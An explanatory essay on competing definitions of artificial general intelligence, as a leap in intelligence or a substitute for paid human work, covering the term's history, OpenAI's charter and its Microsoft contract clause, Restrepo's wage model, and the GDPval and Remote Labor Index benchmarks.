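# Is AGI a new step in intelligence or a substitute for human labour?

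## Two meanings of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with something like the range of human intelligence. A chess program can only play chess, while a person can learn chess, keep accounts, raise a child and argue about the news. Researchers disagree about what "general" requires. Some think it requires the ability to do the work that people do for pay. Others use the term to mean a new step in intelligence, whatever its effect on jobs.

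Two imaginary programs show how much the two meanings of AGI can differ. One does an accountant's whole job, including the calls with clients, but never learns anything beyond what its makers built in. The other masters any unfamiliar game within minutes but would be useless in any job. People who think of AGI as a substitute for workers would count the accounting program as at least part of it, and a few thousand such programs, one per occupation, as the whole thing. Those who think of AGI as a new kind of intelligence would choose the game player and see the accounting program as just more ordinary software.

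AGI can mean AI able to do most or all paid human work at least as well as people do (the **labour reading**). It can also mean a new step in intelligence, different in kind from earlier AI, whatever its effect on jobs (the **leap reading**).

A clear case of the labour reading is the definition in METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems: AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that run for months. This is a claim about what a machine can do. What happens to employment and wages is a further question, and METR treats it as open, since it depends on how fast firms adopt the machines and what regulators allow. (Some definitions do skip ability and name an economic result. METR cites one that asks for 10% growth in world GDP.)

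The accounting example is a bit unfair to the labour reading. Tax law changes and clients bring new problems, so a program that learned nothing would soon be a bad accountant. Perhaps doing most jobs well already requires an ability to learn. But the program's makers could also keep rewriting it, and then they would be the ones learning.

The definitions also disagree about real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on efficient learning did not, and the economic ones left it undecided, because a good score on cognitive tasks is not evidence that a machine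 can substitute for anyone's labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, and AI has advanced since. The definitions still measure different quantities, so more data on one will not settle whether a system meets another.

### What a leap could be

People also use "leap" to mean at least three different things, and a system could make one of these leaps without the others.

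One meaning of artificial general intelligence is the step from narrow to general AI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as their example of narrow AI. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not apply that skill to anything else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They compare this reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person each time the person meets a new kind of task.

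If that is the leap, it may already have happened. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived with large language models, the neural networks at the core of most current general-purpose AI, which developers train to predict text. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) explains their reasoning that predicting the next word takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

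Other people mean a leap from present AI to a capacity that humans have and machines lack, though they disagree about which capacity. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn much better from far less. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, has been using Astra, the model whose release in September 2026 OpenAI linked to the arrival of AGI. He finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. François Chollet, a French computer scientist, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Bach and Goertzel, at least, think the leap is still to come. But the capacity that machines are said to lack keeps changing. Musser points out that after each earlier advance, in chess, Go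 and chatbots, the field redrew the line between machine and human to keep the two apart.

Some people use "AGI" to mean the leap from human level to superintelligence, which is intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly every field. The early AGI researchers fully expected machines to get there, since the human level is, in Goertzel's words, "an arbitrary point", but they kept AGI and superintelligence apart. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. This sets the standard for AGI so high that no human would meet it.

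A definition of AGI can ignore jobs and focus on mental ability without requiring a leap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), lists ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes measuring what share of a sample of adults a system outperforms on each. A system that rose from the 49th percentile to the 51st on its weakest faculty would then exceed the human median on all ten. That would matter, and Burnell and colleagues think a machine with the full set of human abilities would mark "a historic moment". But the system would be almost the same as it was just before it passed the median.

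### Generality and level

Arguments about AGI often confuse generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, with level, how well it performs a given task compared with people. A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The grid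 classifies AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a narrow virtuoso. It classifies ChatGPT and similar systems as general but "emerging", the level below competent, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) describes as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would replace the narrow and general categories with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

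*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks for which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Under this definition, calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone names the performance level. The first chatbots were general at the level of a clumsy beginner, but they could do little at the level of a seasoned professional. Morris and colleagues' grid also leaves open which tasks to use and how many of them a system must handle to move out of the narrow column.

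Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor at long-term planning. AGI researchers accept part of this. Goertzel grants that no real system will ever be totally general. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online introduction to the field, quotes an early statement by Wang and Goertzel that they mean a potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

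That reply seems good enough to defend the idea that generality is a matter of degree. It does not help much if general intelligence is seen as a single inner faculty that a machine either has or lacks, and some versions of the leap reading come close to that view. The labour reading is safer here because it requires only that machines do the jobs, however many faculties that takes.

### Where the term came from

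The earliest known use of the term already contains both meanings. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a warning about future arms races, to name AI that could run a war economy by itself. By his definition, such a system must match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, and be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it. The definition also compares the system with a worker or soldier, because it must be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

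Gubrud emphasised that his systems could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. But he did not expect the replacement to stop at human level. A machine that reasons as well as a person can also work without breaks, access databases immediately, calculate quickly, and be copied in huge numbers, with no copy needing twenty years of schooling. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence probably means surpassing it. If he is right, AGI in the labour sense leads directly to AGI beyond human level, through speed and numbers rather than a new way of thinking.

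The term's current use has a separate origin. Around 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative and emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel admits in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the name, and he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that it "lacked a certain pizazz". He found out about Gubrud only later.

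The book came out in the middle of that decade, and the people who adopted its title as a term were mostly frustrated with narrow AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term was an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, found it insulting because she thought it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the supposedly frivolous work on games later contributed to machine intelligence.

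This version of AGI has little to do with jobs. The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Peter Voss argued similarly, in *Essentials of general intelligence*, that a generally intelligent system is marked more by its ability to acquire skills than by having many of them.

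In 2005, by contrast, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample of occupations, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

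In an abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson claims that real human-level AI would imply that machines could take over most paid tasks. The converse does not follow, which leaves a gap in his jobs test, the best known of its kind. Engineers might automate most paid tasks with thousands of special-purpose programs, such as one for accounting and another for paralegal work, none of which would have human-level intelligence. Nilsson partly addresses this gap by arguing against that approach and in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs, so he meant the test for systems that can learn. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel and Bach, adopted his goal for AGI in 2012 because human intelligence is so varied that they saw no practical way to measure all of it in fine detail.

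### From every task to tasks at a computer

Much of Nilsson's list involves manual work, which many later definitions of AGI leave out. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) traces the change. AGI first meant a machine that could do any task a human could, including making coffee and fixing a car. The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, though that date fits the ambition better than the phrase. Then robotics fell behind the rest of computing, and most of the field settled for tasks that a person could do at a computer. More recently, some have settled for most of the "economically valuable" tasks at a computer, such as coding and writing accurate prose. OpenAI's charter also refers to "economically valuable work", but doesn't limit it to work at a computer.

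Each narrowing of the definition made AGI easier to achieve without making any machine more capable. A machine that could learn whatever a person can learn at a keyboard might well be a new step in intelligence, even if it couldn't do physical work. Excluding physical tasks weakens the labour reading more, because roofing and dishwashing are paid work, and a machine that can do neither replaces only part of a workforce. The restriction to economically valuable tasks then excludes much that people do well but aren't paid for.

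### Systems and tests

To apply any of these definitions, researchers have to test a real system, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. The scores need careful interpretation because a model's training data may have included the answers. Mitchell also warns that a machine that matches a person's exam score can't necessarily do what that person can do.

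The system under test is often an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses software tools without instruction at each step. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* describes the usual construction as a model inside a planning loop, with tools and an external memory. The software around the model during a test, called the harness, controls what the model can see, remember and use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and harness together, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system anyway. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. An employer can accept this, just as they would accept an accountant using a calculator. It is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a new step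 in intelligence, because part of the score may reflect the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

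## OpenAI's charter: AGI defined by paid work

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known version of the labour reading. In the charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its concern for safety and gets close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

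OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work. *Our vision for the future of AGI* repeats the mission but describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the leap reading. In April 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI.

### What the definition leaves open

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that a person has to steer at every step, but it doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. A program might draft better contracts than any lawyer while the firm using it still requires a lawyer to approve each draft. The program does nearly all the work if approval takes five minutes, but perhaps less than half if the lawyer has to check every clause against the client's file.

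"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that does a clerk's work perfectly but costs a hundred times the clerk's wage outperforms the clerk on quality, yet no employer would buy it. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, whereas METR's definition specifies experts. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* paraphrases the test as outperforming "most humans", which applies "most" to the people instead of the work.

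Whether an AI system meets the charter's test depends on how we measure "most" work. In an invented economy of 100 workers, 60 do manual jobs for 30 hours a week at $20 an hour, and 40 do desk jobs for 50 hours a week at $40 an hour. A system that can do only the desk jobs, but all of them, can do the work of 40% of the workers, which makes up 53% of the hours and 69% of the wages. It fails the test if we count workers but passes if we count hours or wages. Counting tasks instead of whole jobs could change the result again, because a system might do most of the tasks in every job without being able to do any job in full.

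The phrase "economically valuable work" includes physical work, but a system that does none could still qualify as AGI if work is measured by wages. The phrase also doesn't quite mean paid work. A parent and a nanny may spend the afternoon doing the same things, but wage statistics count only the nanny's work.

### The case for defining AGI by work

Although vague, a definition based on work is a sensible choice for the charter, in which OpenAI commits itself to spreading the benefits of AGI widely and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". Most adults depend on wages, their own or a relative's. If machines could do most of the work that earns those wages, there would be large questions about who would receive the income and what would happen to the bargaining power of people whose labour nobody needs. These questions would arise whether or not the machines understood anything.

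Defining AGI by paid work also requires no theory of what intelligence or understanding is. Gopnik doubts that general intelligence exists, and Chollet thinks intelligence is efficient learning, but they could agree on whether a machine had translated a contract correctly. Employers routinely judge work without such a theory, as when a firm looks at a translator's translations before hiring them.

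### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

The strongest form of this case comes from economics. In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale University works out the long-run effects on growth and wages if machines could do all the work people do. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. His definition is stricter than the charter's because it covers all work instead of most, but looser because the machines may be too expensive for anyone to use them for some jobs.

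Restrepo gives each kind of work a number, α, for the amount of computing power ("compute") that a machine needs to do what a person does in an hour. If no machine can do the work at all, α is infinite. AGI arrives when every α has become finite. He also assumes that the economy's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

work done = hours of human labour + (compute used ÷ α).

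The plus sign means that people and machines are interchangeable in each kind of work, with α units of compute replacing one hour of human labour.

He then divides work into two groups. **Bottleneck work** is essential to continued economic growth. As the economy grows, either the quantity of this work grows too or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, and advancing science. **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extraordinarily expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support, and thinks academic economics may belong here too.

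All bottleneck work eventually goes to machines, at least in part. If machines did everything except deliver goods, factories would produce more as compute grew, while the number of human drivers stayed the same. An extra hour of delivery would become worth far more than an extra hour of manufacturing. At some point it would be worth putting compute into delivery, even if machines were very inefficient at it. The same reasoning applies to any other bottleneck.

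Restrepo rejects an objection that an economist might raise, that people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best, as countries do when they trade. He argues that complete specialisation stops making sense when one trading partner keeps growing and the other doesn't. The growing partner ends up producing both goods, because the small one can't supply enough of either.

Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, an hour of a person's labour has the same effect as α extra units of compute. The economy then behaves as if it had a single resource. If all work is bottleneck work, the result is

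output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the whole workforce measured in compute, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Doubling the combined resource doubles output. The workforce stays fixed while compute grows, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute. Any supplementary work that people keep adds something on top, and it doesn't slow growth.

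The same equation determines wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine needs 20 units of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping, and that each unit of compute adds $2 to output wherever it is used. The bookkeeper's wage would then be 20 × $2 = $40 an hour. If she asked for $50, her employer would save money by running the machine, and if she accepted $30, other firms would compete to hire her because each hour of her work frees compute worth $40.

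Now suppose the whole workforce consists of 100 such bookkeepers, who together are worth 2,000 units of compute. If the economy has another 2,000 units in its data centres, output is $8,000 an hour and wages are $4,000, or half. If the data centres grow to 198,000 units, output rises to $400,000 an hour, but wages are still $4,000, which is now 1%. Nobody's pay has fallen, but nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the computers.

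This limit also applies to supplementary work. If reproducing an hour of a singer's performance would take 50 units of compute at $2 each, the singer can't earn more than $100 an hour for long, because a machine would then be cheaper. Restrepo concludes that people who keep such work earn less than this ceiling, because automating it would cost more than paying them.

Restrepo argues that workers' total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive market, nobody would leave such a zone for less. He admits that the argument fails if people and machines also compete for something else that is scarce, such as land. Some workers could also lose income even if total wages rise. If progress depends on sudden improvements in software, the pay of people with a scarce skill could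 drop as soon as a machine can do the last of their tasks. If compute limits automation instead, the change is more gradual.

Restrepo's estimates suggest that the limit is far off. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and, using a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at about 10^21. By those figures, the computers matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, in a world with billions of people, so the workforce would still have supplied by far the larger share of the combined computing power. His wage result describes an economy with vastly more computers than the world had then.

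The model doesn't require a leap in intelligence. Each kind of work has its own α, so a separate narrow program for each job would satisfy the definition. Restrepo explicitly distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. When he lets machines do scientific research as well, growth speeds up, but it doesn't explode unless the supply of compute does. If he is right, machines could reduce labour's share of income to almost nothing without a new kind of intelligence.

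But he assumes, without trying to show it, that machines can replace people in everything. The hardest cases are jobs in which customers want a person. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and he asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superb artificial doctor. His reply is persuasive for medicine but seems weaker for a wedding singer or a priest, where people may partly want a human being to do the job. If no amount of compute would satisfy them, α is infinite, and the cost of compute no longer limits the wage.

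It also matters whether machines can do all bottleneck work or only most of it. Suppose they could do nine tenths of it and people had to do the rest. As output grew, the remaining human work would become more valuable, and wages for it would rise. That economy would meet OpenAI's definition, but labour's share of income need not collapse. The collapse that makes the labour reading attractive therefore depends on a higher threshold than the one in the charter.

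### Objections about value, cost and law

One objection is that economic value depends on what other people will pay for, so it isn't a property of a mind. Offices once employed clerks to do sums by hand. Someone who can multiply long numbers quickly today has the same ability but can't make a living from it. If whether a machine counts as AGI depends on the value of what it does, a change in demand could bring it closer to AGI or further away without any change in the machine.

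A defender of the charter can reply that economic value only selects the tasks, and that whether the machine outperforms people at them is still a question about its abilities. The defender can add that paid work is so varied that a change in the price of any one skill hardly affects the total. This reply seems right, and it is enough for someone worried about wages. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the machine is intelligent in a new way, because buyers have no reason to pay more for the tasks that would reveal this.

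A more practical objection is that how much work machines do also depends on costs, laws and the speed of adoption. Reuters asks whether anyone could measure performance at most work without deploying the system, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns delayed deployment. If one country let AI systems prescribe medicines and its neighbour forbade it, the same system could be AGI in one country but not the other under a test of how much work machines actually do.

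The usual reply is to test what a system can do under trial conditions, regardless of whether it is adopted, as OpenAI's GDPval does with samples of professional work. Restrepo similarly distinguishes work that machines could do from work that it makes sense to give them. This answers most of the objection, but some work depends partly on having the legal authority to do it. Even if a machine wrote a better judgment than any judge could, the case would remain undecided until a judge signed it. Until the law changes, it is hard to say what outperforming a person in such a job would mean.

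Cost is harder to set aside. If a haircut takes $5,000 worth of compute and robotics, a machine can cut hair in Restrepo's sense, but every barber still has a job. If the definition ignores cost, AGI could therefore arrive with no effect on employment. People who care about the labour reading because of its consequences should probably include cost, and accept that a fall in the price of chips or electricity could then suddenly make an existing system count as AGI.

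### The tractor problem

The list of jobs also changes, partly because machines take over some of them. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on the land. Tractors, harvesters and other machines now do most of that work, and do it far better than people did. Machines therefore outperform humans at most of the work that was economically valuable in 1800. Yet nobody thinks a tractor is generally intelligent. Tractors aren't highly autonomous, but a self-driving one would be no more general.

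One fix is to require that AI can still do most of the work after the economy has adjusted. When machines took over farming, people moved into factories, shops and offices. Tractors could not do those new jobs, so the revised definition correctly excludes them.

Under the repaired measure, however, an AI system could do all the intellectual work in a country and still count as no more general than a tractor. In another invented economy, 60 of every 100 workers have desk jobs. An AI system learns to do all of those jobs at almost no cost, and the 60 people retrain as builders, nurses and mechanics. Desk work is now so cheap that it accounts for only 3% of what people spend. Farm machinery might account for a similar share in an economy that has adjusted to tractors.

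Measuring work by quantity instead of price doesn't help. The AI system might do billions of hours' worth of desk work, easily most of the total. But harvesting today's crops with scythes would also take an enormous number of people, so the tractor does well on this measure too. Using today's list of jobs avoids that result but brings back the original problem. Ordinary software could gradually come to do half of today's tasks over fifty years, and the definition of AGI would then be met even though nothing remarkable had happened.

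The AI system in the example could probably take on new kinds of desk work as they appeared, unlike the tractor, which could never do the office jobs that farm workers moved into. The repair therefore works best as a test of whether machines can keep up with people as they move into new jobs. Machines could pass by learning the new jobs, in which case the labour reading includes part of the leap reading. They could also pass if engineers built a new machine each time, quickly enough that people never got far ahead.

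So the repair succeeds in excluding tractors, and it gives a defensible verdict on the desk-work system as well: a machine that leaves people with most of the paid work hasn't replaced them. Its cost is that nobody can apply it when a system first appears. They would have to wait for the economy to adjust, which took generations in the case of farming. (Restrepo avoids the difficulty by fixing the list of work at the start. No new kind of job ever appears in his model.)

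### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, the charter's definition of AGI had financial consequences. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. According to Reuters, OpenAI insisted on getting back the exclusive rights to its technology once it achieved AGI.

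The wording became public in 2026, when the contract was an exhibit in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item, quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". On a strict reading, a collection of special-purpose programs would satisfy the charter but not the contract, though it is unclear whether the lawyers intended this difference.

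Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Information, a technology news site, reported this in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, since the companies hadn't disclosed the agreement itself. Simon Willison quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

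The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. Several things depended on the panel's answer:

- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.
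- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Other rights no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition of AGI to apply. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that these terms still held, and Willison quotes their confirmation that the contractual definition was unchanged.

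Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from the time, also describes the quoted phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Both are very likely right, since payments that continue regardless of technological progress can't stop when AGI arrives. The announcement doesn't cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, which had also depended on AGI. But when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, he added that the term no longer had a contractual trigger,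 according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

### Why AGI makes a poor contract term

The charter's definition gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposing interests once it was used in a contract, though it might have been good enough for a mission statement. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and under the 2025 terms those payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to argue that AGI had arrived and Microsoft to argue that it hadn't, and they could dispute any gap in the charter's wording in court.

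Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, even though this doesn't make the definition false. He compares it to a safety rule written by the firm it regulates. He thinks people should ask who may certify that a system meets a definition, and who may change the definition later. Under the Microsoft contract, the two companies could change the definition themselves, and they changed the terms whenever they could agree to.

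Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters. Early bonds had vague terms, and one bond led to a five-year legal fight over what it covered after a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved to triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Drug companies similarly tie some payments to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

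The $100 billion threshold looks like an attempt at a trigger of this kind, since accountants can count profits. But the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of AGI on either reading. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product that nobody else could sell, and a system that could do every job might earn its makers very little if competitors offered the same thing for less.

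A contract based on the leap reading would have different problems. The parties could name a test of learning or reasoning and a passing score, which would be easier to check than "most economically valuable work". But with so much money depending on one test, OpenAI would have a strong reason to prepare its systems for that test in particular. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking", according to Reuters, and would rather see the world economy growing by 10% a year. The score might also have little to do with the return Microsoft wanted on its investment, since a machine could make a real advance in learning without producing any revenue.

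An expert panel can apply either reading of AGI, or a mixture of the two, which may be why the companies chose to use a panel in 2025. Without an agreed definition, the panel's decision could have depended largely on its members, so the argument would have moved to whom to appoint. Economists might want evidence from employers, while researchers who share Chollet's view would ask how quickly the system learned something new.

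In the end OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on calendar dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the licence. Reuters reports that Altman had already told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that would end with AGI, because he expected it soon. The charter still promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, but it names nobody outside OpenAI to judge when that has happened.

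## Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work" but doesn't say how to measure it. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published tests that try to measure it. OpenAI built GDPval from single pieces of professional work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from complete freelance projects. AI systems now do very well on GDPval but still fail most of the RLI, so both scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers produced them.

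### GDPval: single pieces of work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are mostly digital. A language model labelled each occupation's tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. This left 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and audio technicians, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

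People from those occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote the tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and used those 220 for the main scores. The median published task takes a professional five hours, and a quarter take ten hours or more.

Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the expert's work with the machine's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a task's result depends a fair amount on who judges it.

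*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, reproduces a task for the sound technician of a touring band. The band's managers need a one-page drawing of the stage to send to each venue. The request explains who sings, who plays what and who wants to hear whom. Both lead singers wear earpieces but also want a monitor speaker in front of them. The drummer wants a monitor at about ten o'clock, and the bass player needs connection boxes for an accordion and an acoustic guitar. The front of the stage has to be at the bottom of the page, with the monitors numbered anticlockwise from stage right. Stage right is the performers' right, which is on the left of the drawing, so a worker could easily draw the band the wrong way round.

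A sound technician who grades this task sees the request and two unlabelled PDFs, one from the model and one from a professional. If the model's drawing has every connection right but its icons overlap, the grader might still prefer the professional's tidier one. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task. If three verdicts favoured the model, two were ties and four favoured the professional, the model would have won or tied five of the nine, or 56%. The headline score is the same percentage over all 220 tasks.

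The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. A score of 50% on this measure is slightly below parity with professionals, though people often call it parity. Ties count in the model's favour, so a second professional exactly as good as the first would score above 50%.

Presentation also affects the result. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's score rose by about five percentage points when they told it to check its formatting carefully and made a few changes to its harness. Clients pay for good formatting, so it belongs in a test of paid work, though few people would call it a step in intelligence.

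Later models have done much better. OpenAI reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, includes no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis ranks newer models on GDPval tasks. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, but its lead over models from Meta and Kimi was too small to make it a clear winner. The ranking measures models only against each other, with one AI model's score fixed at 1,600 points, so it doesn't show how the leaders compare with a professional.

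### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought examples of past work from freelancers, most of them on the online marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, video, music and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The freelancers also reported how long each project took and what it cost. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but some projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. The whole set cost $143,991.

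The RLI leaves out a lot of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded content writing, because AI systems could already do much of it. Excluding content writing makes sense if the aim is to track progress on work that AI systems can't yet do, but it also means the score understates how much of the freelance market they can handle.

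Three evaluators compare the machine's files for each project with the professional's. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which is which, because the professional's work is their standard of comparison. They give a 1 if a "reasonable client" would refuse the machine's work or it is significantly worse than the professional's, a 2 if it is as good and a client would accept it, and a 3 if it is better. The machine's work is allowed small flaws if the professional's has similar ones. The majority decides the score. The automation rate, which is the main result, is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

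In one project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular (emerald-cut) stone and wants to see it with a stone that is pointed at both ends (marquise-cut). The freelancer gets a photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several models' attempts. The ring by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is much better than earlier ones, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude, and the Center concludes that a client would not accept it as finished work. The project therefore adds nothing to Fable 5's automation rate, which gives no credit for partial success.

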